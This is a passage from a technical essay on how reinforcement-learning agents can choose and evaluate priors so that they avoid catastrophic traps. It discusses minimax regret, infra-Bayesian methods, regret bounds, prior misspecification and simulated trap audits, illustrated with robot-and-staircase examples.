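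Dennis and colleagues prove that the main agent has a minimax-regret policy if it is playing its best response to the generator and antagonist, and they are jointly playing their best response to it. They acknowledge that training may not reach this point. They also prove a theorem that is relevant to traps. If some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then minimax regret selects a policy that does this, provided that every outcome is either a success or a failure and the gap between the two classes is larger than the spread within either. The theorem doesn't apply to Kosoy's pair, because no policy succeeds in both environments.

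On two difficult mazes designed by people, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against the reward-minimising adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random layouts never succeeded. The ranking is convincing for these mazes, but the PAIRED agents still failed most of the time, and each failure meant only the loss of one trial.

Training on the environments with the highest regret can also make learning stop too early. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can only guess, so its regret stays at 1 in each. In ordinary mazes, both the reward and the regret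 are at most 0.9. The generator therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, and the agent never practises on mazes it could learn to solve. Similarly, a robot's training might never move on to ramps if two indistinguishable staircases had the highest regret.

Their solution, ReMiDi, fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the T-mazes, removes those mazes and repeats the game with the rest. Each round keeps the original bound on worst-case regret, and the worst regret among the remaining environments cannot rise.

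Measuring regret is harder because it requires the best policy for each environment, which is usually unknown. PAIRED uses the antagonist in place of that policy. If neither agent has learned to handle icy stairs, both get the same score and the generator gets no reward for including more of them. According to *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), later methods instead store and replay environments with high estimated regret, sometimes with small changes. One estimate compares the agent's predicted value with the highest return it has achieved in that environment, so an agent that has never found the safe route will seem to have little regret.

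Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging environments, and propose one that identifies them better. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an argument that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare, as they usually are when hazards are rare.

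*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects environments by "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. A staircase on which the robot always falls therefore gets the same score as one on which it never falls, and training could drop a hazard before the robot had learned anything about it.

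### Infra-Bayesianism

Minimax regret and maximin choose a policy once, but an agent also has to revise its uncertainty as it learns. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, provides a way to do this. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A policy's lower expectation is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. The agent applies maximin to the distributions by picking the policy with the highest lower expectation.

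An agent can average over hypotheses as a Bayesian would when it has reasonable probabilities for them, and otherwise put them into one set and plan for the worst case. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can predict its own movements with fixed probabilities but can describe people only by a range of possible behaviour. Using sets makes the realisability condition much weaker, because a hypothesis only has to contain the truth, not specify it exactly.

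The obvious way to learn is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, but an agent that does this may abandon its own plans. Suppose a lamp shows green or red with equal probability. If it is green, the robot must choose between the stairs and the corridor, and if it is red, the robot works in a workshop. The robot has two hypotheses and no weights for them:

- Under the "good stairs" hypothesis, the stairs are safe and the workshop is worth 0.
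- Under the "good workshop" hypothesis, the stairs are a trap and the workshop is worth 1.

Before the lamp lights up, the plan "take the stairs if it is green" is worth 0.5 under either hypothesis. The plan "take the corridor if it is green" is worth 0.45 under good stairs and 0.95 under good workshop, so its lower expectation is 0.45. The robot therefore plans to take the stairs. Then the lamp turns green. If the robot simply conditions each hypothesis on this, the stairs are worth 1 or 0, with a lower expectation of 0, and the corridor is worth 0.9. The robot now switches to the corridor, even though its plan already accounted for the lamp turning green.

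Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by storing two extra numbers with each distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. The value of a policy with return f is

λ · E_μ[f] + b.

When the robot makes an observation, it multiplies λ by the observation's probability under μ. It then adds to b the expected reward that its plan would have earned in the cases the observation has ruled out. Here, both hypotheses get λ = 0.5. The good stairs hypothesis gets b = 0, because the workshop would have been worth nothing, and the good workshop hypothesis gets b = 0.5. The stairs are again worth 0.5 under both hypotheses, and the corridor is worth 0.45 or 0.95, so the robot keeps to its plan. A final rescaling of the numbers doesn't change the ranking.

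The example also shows that consistency may require the robot to take a risk. The robot goes down stairs that are certainly a trap under one of its hypotheses, because under that hypothesis it would have done well if the lamp had been red. This is reasonable if the designer cares about the plan's guaranteed average over both colours. A designer who wants the robot to avoid every possible trap it meets might prefer the inconsistent robot.

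*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies learning in bandits where each arm has a set of possible distributions, and an adversary may choose a different one on every pull. Appel and Kosoy extend this to more general decisions. They measure regret against the maximin value of a hypothesis that contains the truth, and show that in some important cases regret can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of rounds, although their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

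These guarantees partly answer the objection that a worst-case agent never takes advantage of a favourable environment. Suppose one hypothesis allows people to block a corridor up to half the time and another allows at most 10%. If people block it less than 10% of the time, both hypotheses are true, and an agent with low regret eventually earns at least about as much as the more favourable hypothesis guarantees. This assumes that the agent can try things and still continue to the next round. In the version with states, the environment resets after every episode, so no trap is permanent.

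### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It handles stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary bandit problems, as the theory predicts.

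Their second test is a bandit in which an unknown mechanism resets the success rates before every pull, within fixed limits. Arm 1 has a rate between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent may choose either arm, depending on its prior. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison had a prior that put all its probability on one extreme combination of rates. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

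They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the agent won't take a second box. The agent made the optimal choice at every level of the predictor's accuracy. The agent knew all the rules and had nothing to learn, so this result has little bearing on how to choose a prior.

The experiment on hazards used a two-armed bandit in which one arm succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe, or it may be risky, in which case the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe that loses the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but none to whether the world was risky. The researchers compared it with a greedy Bayesian agent, which pulls the arm with the higher expected reward, and with Thompson sampling.

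| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior on risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
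| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian.

We can calculate c, the chance of a catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm, from the regret figures. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 40 means 100 wrong pulls. In a risky world, the highest regret is 960, or 9.6 per pull over 100 pulls. Each pull of the trapped arm instead of the other adds 0.3 − (0.7 − 1,000c) = 1,000c − 0.4 on average. Setting this equal to 9.6 gives c = 0.01. An agent that pulled the trapped arm 100 times would then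 have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, which is consistent with the observed rate of 0.650.

Suppose the Bayesian agent knows which arm gives more reward and assigns risky worlds a prior probability of q. It values that arm at 0.7 − 10q and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the trap if q is above 4%. A prior of 5% would have been enough, and so would the 50% that the principle of insufficient reason assigns when there are two kinds of world. At q = 1%, the agent still values the trapped arm at 0.6 and keeps pulling it until the first catastrophe corrects its belief.

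The Bayesian agent failed because its prior was 1% when the true frequency was 99%, so its prior odds were off by a factor of nearly 10,000. The experiment shows that such a prior is dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence for using a set of priors instead of one, because Aryal and colleagues tested no prior between 1% and 99%. On this task, the infra-Bayesian agent behaves almost exactly like a Bayesian agent that is nearly certain the world is risky.

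The same behaviour explains the infra-Bayesian agent's losses in safe worlds. A median regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100, so it never got the evidence that could have shown the world was safe. If we take the medians as typical losses, it beats the greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior only when more than about 6% of worlds are risky. A designer choosing between the two agents therefore still needs a rough estimate of the probability that a world is risky, even though the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't use one.

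The case for the infra-Bayesian agent is that a designer may be wrong about that probability without knowing it. If a catastrophe is unacceptable, losing 40 units in a safe world may be justified to protect against an overconfident prior. But the experiment doesn't include a permanent trap, since an agent goes on pulling arms after a catastrophe. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows linearly, and that they haven't yet extended the method to decisions with several steps or to large sets of hypotheses.

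### Who chooses the set?

A designer who won't name a single probability still has to choose which ones go into the set. In the corridor example, if the designer puts the trap probability between 1% and 9%, the stairs have a lower expectation of 0.91, and a maximin robot takes them. If the range is 1% to 11%, the lower expectation is 0.89, and the robot stays in the corridor. The upper limit determines the action, as the single probability did before.

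This objection is serious, but a limit is sometimes easier to justify than a precise probability. If similar robots have made 300 independent trips down similar stairs without a fall, a true risk above 1% per trip would produce that record less than 5% of the time. The designer can use that evidence to defend 1% as an upper limit without claiming to know whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.5%. Someone still has to judge whether the trips were similar enough to count, and the robot's new wheels may be a good reason to decide they weren't.

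Making the set very large to be safe doesn't work. If it includes every computable environment, for any action there is an environment that punishes it with zero reward forever, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero and maximin gives no reason to choose one over another. A slightly smaller set may leave one safe action, such as doing nothing, and the robot will do nothing forever. It behaves like an agent with a dogmatic prior, even though nobody has claimed the punishments are likely.

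A set also treats a far-fetched trap the same as a probable one. To avoid this, a designer has to judge which traps are improbable and leave them out. The pessimistic agent with a mentor makes this judgement explicit by keeping only the environments with the most posterior weight, so it needs a prior to choose its set. Minimax regret is less sensitive to hopeless environments, but it also cannot discount an improbable environment in which the robot could lose a great deal.

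In environment design, the developer chooses the set by choosing which features the generator can vary. If no parameter controls how wet the floor is, PAIRED can't produce a wet staircase, however much regret one would cause. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be less specific, and might specify only that any trip on an unfamiliar staircase has up to a 1% chance of destroying the robot. That covers wet floors, loose steps and causes nobody has thought of, as long as their combined risk doesn't exceed 1%.

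## How to evaluate a prior

A designer needs to test four things about a prior or set of priors: whether it covers the true environment, whether it lets the agent learn, how much the agent loses if it is wrong, and whether it keeps the agent out of traps. A prior can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, the robot that gives a real trap a weight of only 5% has a prior that covers the true environment, but the robot breaks on its first trip.

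### Coverage

The usual measure of coverage is −log₂ w(e), where w(e) is the prior weight of the true environment e. A weight of 1/1,024 gives a value of 10 bits, and a weight of zero gives an infinite value. This number limits how much worse the mixture can predict than the true environment, however long the agent runs, as in Solomonoff prediction.

The designer doesn't know the true environment, but can compare two priors on records that weren't used to set them. The better prior's mixture gives those records a higher probability. For example, the probability that a building's first two ramps are both slippery is 1.8% under the Beta(1, 9) prior from the ramp example and 1.1% under Beta(10, 89), so a record of such a building is 0.7 bits of evidence for the wider prior, Beta(1, 9). A fair comparison needs many such buildings, and it tests the priors only on the actions that earlier robots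 took.

A low weight on the true environment isn't always a problem. Suppose a bandit has ten arms and the prior allows 100 success rates for each. There are 10²⁰ combinations, so with equal weights the true one has a negative log weight of 66 bits. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, point out that posterior sampling can still have low regret in such problems. The agent only needs to find the best arm, and many other combinations have the same best arm. A more useful measure would be the total weight of all environments in which the same policy does well.

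Good coverage doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 multiplies every ordinary weight by 0.05, a loss of only 4.3 bits. By this measure it is almost as good as the prior it came from, although it can keep the agent on a useless policy forever.

### How much the agent has to learn

For bandits, a measure of how much the agent has to learn is the entropy of the best arm. Let q(a) be the prior probability that arm a is best. The entropy is

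H = −Σ q(a) ln q(a),

measured in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero if the agent is certain which arm is best, and it reaches its maximum of ln K if all K arms are equally likely to be best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, prove that if rewards lie within a range of 1, the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling over T rounds is at most

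√(½ · K · H · T).

With 10 arms and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 107 when all arms are equally likely to be best. It falls to 50 when the entropy is 0.5 nats, for example if the agent gives one arm a 91% chance of being best and each of the other nine a 1% chance.

The proof compares the agent's regret in each round with what it learns. Russo and Van Roy define the information ratio as the square of the expected regret in a round, divided by the expected information that the round provides about which arm is best. They show that this ratio never exceeds K/2 for posterior sampling, so the agent can expect large regret only in a round that it also expects to be informative. The expected information from all the rounds together is at most H nats, which is the amount needed to identify the best arm.

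A prior that links the arms can lower the bound as much as one that favours a particular arm. If each arm's average reward depends linearly on d unknown numbers, d replaces K in the formula. With ten equally likely arms and d = 2, the bound is 48, slightly lower than for the confident prior with unlinked arms. The entropy also excludes any uncertainty that doesn't affect which arm is best. For example, a robot may already know the best route through a building while being unsure about many of the building's details.

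*An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) extends the method to problems with very many actions. For environments that change over time, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) replaces the entropy with the entropy rate, which is the average new uncertainty per round about the best action. If the best of ten arms has a 1% chance of changing in every round, the agent faces about 80 nats of uncertainty over 1,000 rounds, compared with 2.3 if the best arm never changes. Regret then grows in proportion to time.

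These bounds are for bandits, where a bad choice doesn't prevent the agent from choosing well in the next round. If the prior gives weight to environments with traps, the designer also has to check whether the class of environments is learnable.

### Confident but wrong

Suppose a prior assigns probability 1 to arm 1 being best. Its entropy over which arm is best is zero, so the bound on Bayesian regret is zero too. If arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.3 and another arm with probability 0.7, an agent that always plays arm 1 loses 400 successes on average in 1,000 rounds. The bound is still correct, because Bayesian regret averages over environments drawn from the agent's prior, and this prior gives the actual environment probability zero. Liu and Li use the same extreme case to show that Bayesian regret can't identify a good prior, since its definition assumes that the prior is right.

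A less extreme prior can also look better than it is. The prior that gives one arm a 91% chance of being best has a smaller bound than the uniform prior, 50 against 107. But if the best arm is one that it gave a 1% chance, the guarantee for that group of environments is 100 times weaker. Over 100,000 rounds, that guarantee is 50,000, compared with about 10,700 for the uniform prior. A designer who looked only at the average would choose the prior that protects much less against being wrong.

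Liu and Li measure regret in one fixed environment instead. They prove that when the prior gives the true model a small weight p, regret grows at most like √(T/p), provided no single observation can shift the odds between the models by more than a fixed factor. When p is close to 1, regret grows at most like √((1 − p)T), so raising the weight from 50% to 99% lowers this bound about sevenfold.

Neither rate can be improved in general. To show this for small p, Liu and Li use a bandit in which arm 2 succeeds half the time under both models. Arm 1 is slightly better than arm 2 under the true model and slightly worse under the false one, so the agent learns only by pulling arm 1. With a weight of 1% on the true model, the agent initially pulls arm 1 only about once in a hundred pulls. This is good evidence that posterior sampling can explore too little with a poor prior. But the constants in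 the upper and lower bounds for small p differ by a factor of more than 350,000, so the bounds show how regret changes with p but not how large it will be.

Non-Bayesian methods can have the same problem. Liu and Li compare posterior sampling with EXP4, which treats each model as an expert and uses the prior to set the experts' initial weights. When they tune EXP4 to benefit from a good prior, its worst-case guarantee depends on a bad prior in almost the same way as posterior sampling's does.

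Their proofs also show that the expected value of 1/w never changes, where w is the current weight of the true model. This is reassuring because it means that bad luck rarely ruins a prior that gives the true model a reasonable weight. In the bandit with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, suppose the first hypothesis is true and starts with weight 0.5, so 1/w is 2. After a pull of arm 1, the weight is 0.7 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3. The average of 1/w is 0.7/0.7 + 0.3/0.3, which is still 2. Because this average never changes, the weight of a true model that starts at 0.5 has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 0.005, whatever the agent does.

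### The cost of using the wrong prior

An agent that can recover from its mistakes may need only a tiny prior weight on the true environment if its horizon is long enough, but many tasks are short. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. They calculate how much an agent loses over a short horizon if its prior differs from the true distribution of environments.

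They measure the difference by the total-variation distance ε, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. Let H now be the number of steps, and B the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two arms in the same environment. Compared with posterior sampling under the correct prior, posterior sampling under the wrong prior loses at most

2 · H² · ε · B.

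For 10 steps, a distance of 0.001 and a reward range of 1, the bound is 0.2 out of a possible 10. If a catastrophe increases the reward range to 1,000, the bound is 200.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. After the same history, the probability that they choose different actions is at most the distance between their posteriors. Averaged over histories, that distance is at most 2ε. Over H steps, the wrong prior therefore changes what happens with probability at most 2Hε, which is 2% in the example. When it does, the loss is at most H · B.

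The bound is useless once 2Hε exceeds 1, because no agent can lose more than H · B. For the bound to be useful, the priors have to be within 0.05 of each other at 10 steps and within 0.0005 at 1,000 steps.

A prior can also be close to the correct one yet omit a serious hazard. Suppose one building in 1,000 contains a trap, and a designer's prior leaves it out but is otherwise perfect. The prior's distance from the correct one is 0.001. If rewards have a range of 1,000 per step and the robot takes 10 steps, it may lose as much as 10,000 in the building with the trap, an average of 10 per building. A designer who sees only the average can't distinguish this from a loss of 10 in every building.

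The comparison is also with posterior sampling under the correct prior, not with the best policy. As the stairs example showed, posterior sampling may enter a trap even when its prior is right, and if both agents destroyed themselves, the difference between them would be zero.

Exact Bayes-optimal planning depends less on the horizon. Moving the prior by a distance of ε changes the average difference in value between any two policies by at most 2 · H · ε · B. A planner with the wrong prior therefore loses at most that much compared with the best policy under the correct prior. This limit is 0.02 in the first example, but it rises to 20 if the range is 1,000, so exact planning doesn't solve the problem of catastrophes either.

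Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the H² in their bound is unavoidable for posterior sampling in the worst case. When there are many more arms than steps and ε is very small, they construct two priors for which the loss is close to ½ · H² · ε, a quarter of the upper bound with B = 1. Some real priors may be much less sensitive.

Their bound also covers algorithms that draw several environments before acting, but it grows with the number of draws. For a version that looks one step ahead in a 20-armed bandit and draws 10 samples at each stage, the multiplier is 4,600. At 10 steps and a distance of 0.001, the bound is 920, although the agent can lose at most 10. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether looking ahead is fragile.

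### How many tasks it takes to learn a good enough prior

A designer learning a prior from earlier tasks can use the same bound to find how small ε must be for the loss to be acceptable, and then needs enough tasks to bring ε below that level. Simchowitz and colleagues calculate how many tasks this takes for two kinds of bandit. In one kind, rewards are either 0 or 1 and each arm's success rate has its own Beta prior, and the number of tasks grows like K²/ε², ignoring logarithms. The agent has to pull the same arm at least twice in a task, because single pulls are enough to estimate the average success rate but not how much it varies between tasks.

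If rewards are normally distributed and the prior links the arms, the number of tasks needed grows like K⁴/ε², because the agent also has to estimate how each pair of arms varies together. Doubling the number of arms then takes about 16 times as many tasks. Doubling the horizon does too, because ε must fall to a quarter of its value to keep the guaranteed loss the same. These are only growth rates, since the constants depend on the true prior, which the designer doesn't know. The agent also explores every arm, so dangerous actions are as much a problem for this method as for MetaTS.

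Their experiments show what each part of the prior contributes. One experiment used six arms in two groups of three, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, and gave the agent 10 pulls per task. Posterior sampling with the correct prior did best. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, an agent that learned both the averages and the correlations did nearly as well, while one that learned only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward. The published learning curves overstate the performance of both learning agents, because each point shows the result for whichever length of exploration had worked best.

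Another experiment varied the prior and the algorithm separately. The agent faced one of 16 possible tasks, each with 20 arms and fixed rewards. Four of the arms never gave high rewards but could quickly reveal which task the agent was in. The correct prior put 90% of its weight on four of the tasks, and the wrong prior gave all 16 equal weight. Posterior sampling never pulled a revealing arm under either prior, because those arms were not the best choice in any task. The algorithm that looked one step ahead pulled them first, and with the correct prior it did much better than any version of posterior sampling. Correcting the prior could not make up for posterior sampling's failure to pull the revealing arms.

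### Changing the prior and nothing else

To find out what a prior contributes, an experimenter should ideally vary the prior while keeping the environment and the algorithm fixed. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, report such a comparison on the Chain problem, in which an agent moves along five states. One action moves the agent forward and gives a reward only in the last state. The other returns it to the start and gives a fifth of that reward. With probability 0.2, the chosen action has the other's effect.

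The comparison used three priors, all of which cover the truth:

- The tied prior contains the correct structure and leaves one slip probability unknown.
- The semi-tied prior allows a different slip probability for each action.
- The full prior has an independent Dirichlet distribution for each of the ten state-action pairs.

The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 steps. The best policy for the true environment scores 3,677.

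| Algorithm | Tied | Semi-tied | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEETLE (compresses the space of beliefs) | 3,650 | 3,648 | 1,754 |
| BOSS (assumes the best of several sampled environments) | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |
| Planning with average transition probabilities | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| The same, with a bonus of order 1/n for actions tried n times | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,430 |
| The same, with a bonus of order 1/√n | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,462 |
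| The same, with a bonus for uncertainty under the posterior | 3,645 | 3,637 | 3,465 |

With the tied prior, every algorithm came within 1% of the optimum. Replacing it with the full prior reduced BEETLE's reward by more than half, but reduced that of the best bonus method by only 5%. The standard errors were 20 to 50 points, so most of the smaller differences mean little. The experimenters also tuned the size of the bonus separately for each entry, which probably hides some of the harm done by the weaker priors. None of the priors was wrong, so the table measures the benefit of correct structure, not the harm done by a false belief.

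Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared two priors over the location of a reward dispenser in a 10 by 10 grid maze. The uniform prior gave every location the same weight, while the ordered prior favored locations early in a numbered list that began at the agent's starting corner. When the dispenser always gave a reward, the agent with the ordered prior did significantly better because it searched nearby before going deeper into the maze.

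The two agents also used different algorithms. The uniform agent planned with the whole mixture, while the ordered one acted on the first hypothesis in its list that experience had not ruled out. So the experiment can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the algorithm. The uniform agent's planner had difficulty when observations ruled out many hypotheses at once, and the agent did worse with the reliable dispenser than with one that gave a reward only 75% of the time.

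In another test, Aslanides and colleagues kept the planner and changed the class of environments. In one class, the agent knew the maze but not the dispenser's location, while in the other it was uncertain about every tile. The agent earned more with the second class, although it started with less information. It kept looking for better dispensers after finding one, whereas with the first class it stopped exploring. Extra information that is correct can't lower a perfect planner's average reward, so the advantage probably comes from the approximate planner, which looked only six steps ahead.

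*Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) addresses the wider problem of comparing Bayesian agents. A useful experiment for choosing a prior would keep the settings the same and run each algorithm with a range of priors, from accurate to badly wrong, rather than only the two extremes used in the trap-bandit experiment.

### Prior predictive checks

A designer can find many mistakes in a prior before running any agent by doing a prior predictive check. The designer draws an environment from the prior, runs a chosen policy in it, records the history, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the simulated histories look absurd to someone who knows the real environment, the prior needs to change.

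Suppose a robot has a seemingly neutral prior, a uniform Beta(1, 1), for the chance that a staircase breaks it. In a building with 20 staircases, simulations from this prior will show about ten of them breaking the robot on its first trip, which any building manager could say is wrong.

The check can also reveal that a prior omits correlations between hazards. If the prior gives each of the 20 staircases an independent 10% chance of being a trap, a building has two traps on average, and about 12% of buildings have none. Records might show instead that 90% of buildings have none and that in the rest every staircase is a trap. The average is the same, but a robot with the independent prior wouldn't learn from one trap to avoid the other staircases in that building.

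The designer should simulate many policies, including some that the agent itself would never choose. If the designer simulates only the policy that a dogmatic prior protects, the histories will look normal, because the punishing environment behaves like the ordinary ones as long as the agent follows that policy. As soon as the simulated agent does anything else, 91% of the histories show zero reward forever. This makes the fault obvious, whereas a coverage check could hardly detect it.

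A prior predictive check relies on someone noticing what is wrong, so it works well for familiar hazards such as stairs but poorly for a new kind of reactor. It is also unlikely to show very rare hazards. If a trap has a prior weight of one in a million, a few thousand simulations will almost certainly miss it, whether or not that weight is reasonable.

### Counting trap entries

To test whether a prior keeps an agent out of traps, the designer has to run the prior with the algorithm that will use it. Sorg and colleagues' second experiment, which uses the game Hunt the Wumpus, shows why. An agent with one arrow explores a 4 by 4 cave that contains a monster and hidden pits. It can smell the monster and feel a breeze near a pit, but entering a pit or the monster's location ends its only life. Killing the monster earns a reward of 1, and other steps earn -0.01.

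All the agents had the correct prior and updated it correctly, but most of the algorithms made poor use of it, even though it contained everything the agents needed to know about the pits. Over 500 caves, the agent with a bonus for posterior uncertainty averaged 0.508, planning without a bonus averaged 0.266, and BOSS averaged 0.183. BOSS assumed that the most favourable sampled environment was the true one, so it turned and shot its arrow on the first step. An agent that wastes its arrow also gets no reward, so the scores don't measure how often each agent died.

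An audit of trap entries would count these deaths directly. The designer builds simulated environments with known traps, including some to which the prior gives little weight, and runs the complete agent in each. Every environment also needs a harmless twin that looks the same at first. Otherwise, an agent that never does anything would get a perfect score. For the Bayes-optimal robot that can inspect the stairs at a cost of 0.01, the audit would give these results:

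| Prior weight on the trap | Behaviour | Value if the stairs are a trap | Value if they are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Goes straight down | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | Inspects first | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 95% | Stays in the corridor | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the stairs are a trap, a prior that gives the trap 5% probability covers the truth only 2.3 bits better than one that gives it 1%, but the robot survives with the first prior and not with the second. A 95% prior has much better coverage than either, but it also keeps the robot off stairs that are safe.

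Each audit run has to last as long as the agent will operate. The posterior-sampling robot with a trap weight of 99% almost always takes the stairs eventually, but an audit that stopped after ten draws would detect this only about 10% of the time. An audit also needs enough runs. The 300 safe trips in the previous section supported an upper limit of 1%, but a limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 safe runs. Simulation makes that many runs practical, but they are only as realistic as the simulated hazards.

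### Scoring one prior by another

To combine such results into a single score, the designer has to weight each test environment, and those weights are themselves a prior. Suppose the robot can't inspect the stairs, and two designers propose trap probabilities of 5% and 20%. A robot with the first prior takes the stairs, while a robot with the second stays in the corridor. The robot whose prior matches the evaluator's scores higher. If the evaluator assigns the trap a probability of 5%, the first robot scores 0.95 and the second 0.9. If the evaluator assigns it 20%, the scores are 0.8 and 0.9.

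Legg-Hutter intelligence has the same circularity, since it averages an agent's performance using simplicity weights that depend on a reference machine. Bayesian regret has it too when the average is taken over the agent's own prior. Aslanides and colleagues described weak asymptotic optimality as the only non-trivial criterion then known for general environments that doesn't depend on such a subjective choice. But an agent can meet that criterion after falling into a trap, so it doesn't help us choose a prior that avoids traps.

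Averaging a prior's results over test environments requires weighting those environments, and the weights are themselves a prior. Sampling the environments from the real world reduces this circularity. If a company tests its robot in 200 randomly chosen buildings, the frequency of each kind of building supplies the weights. The company still has to assume that future buildings will resemble these, and the sample will probably miss a hazard found in one building in 1,000. Judging a prior by its worst result avoids the weights, but the evaluator then has to choose which environments to include.

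The evaluator often doesn't need exact weights. Inspecting the stairs is the best choice for any trap probability between about 1.1% and 90%, so evaluators with very different beliefs would still choose the 5% prior from the audit table. But an evaluator who has never thought of the trap would leave the trapped staircase out of the audit and give the highest score to the prior that sends the robot straight down.
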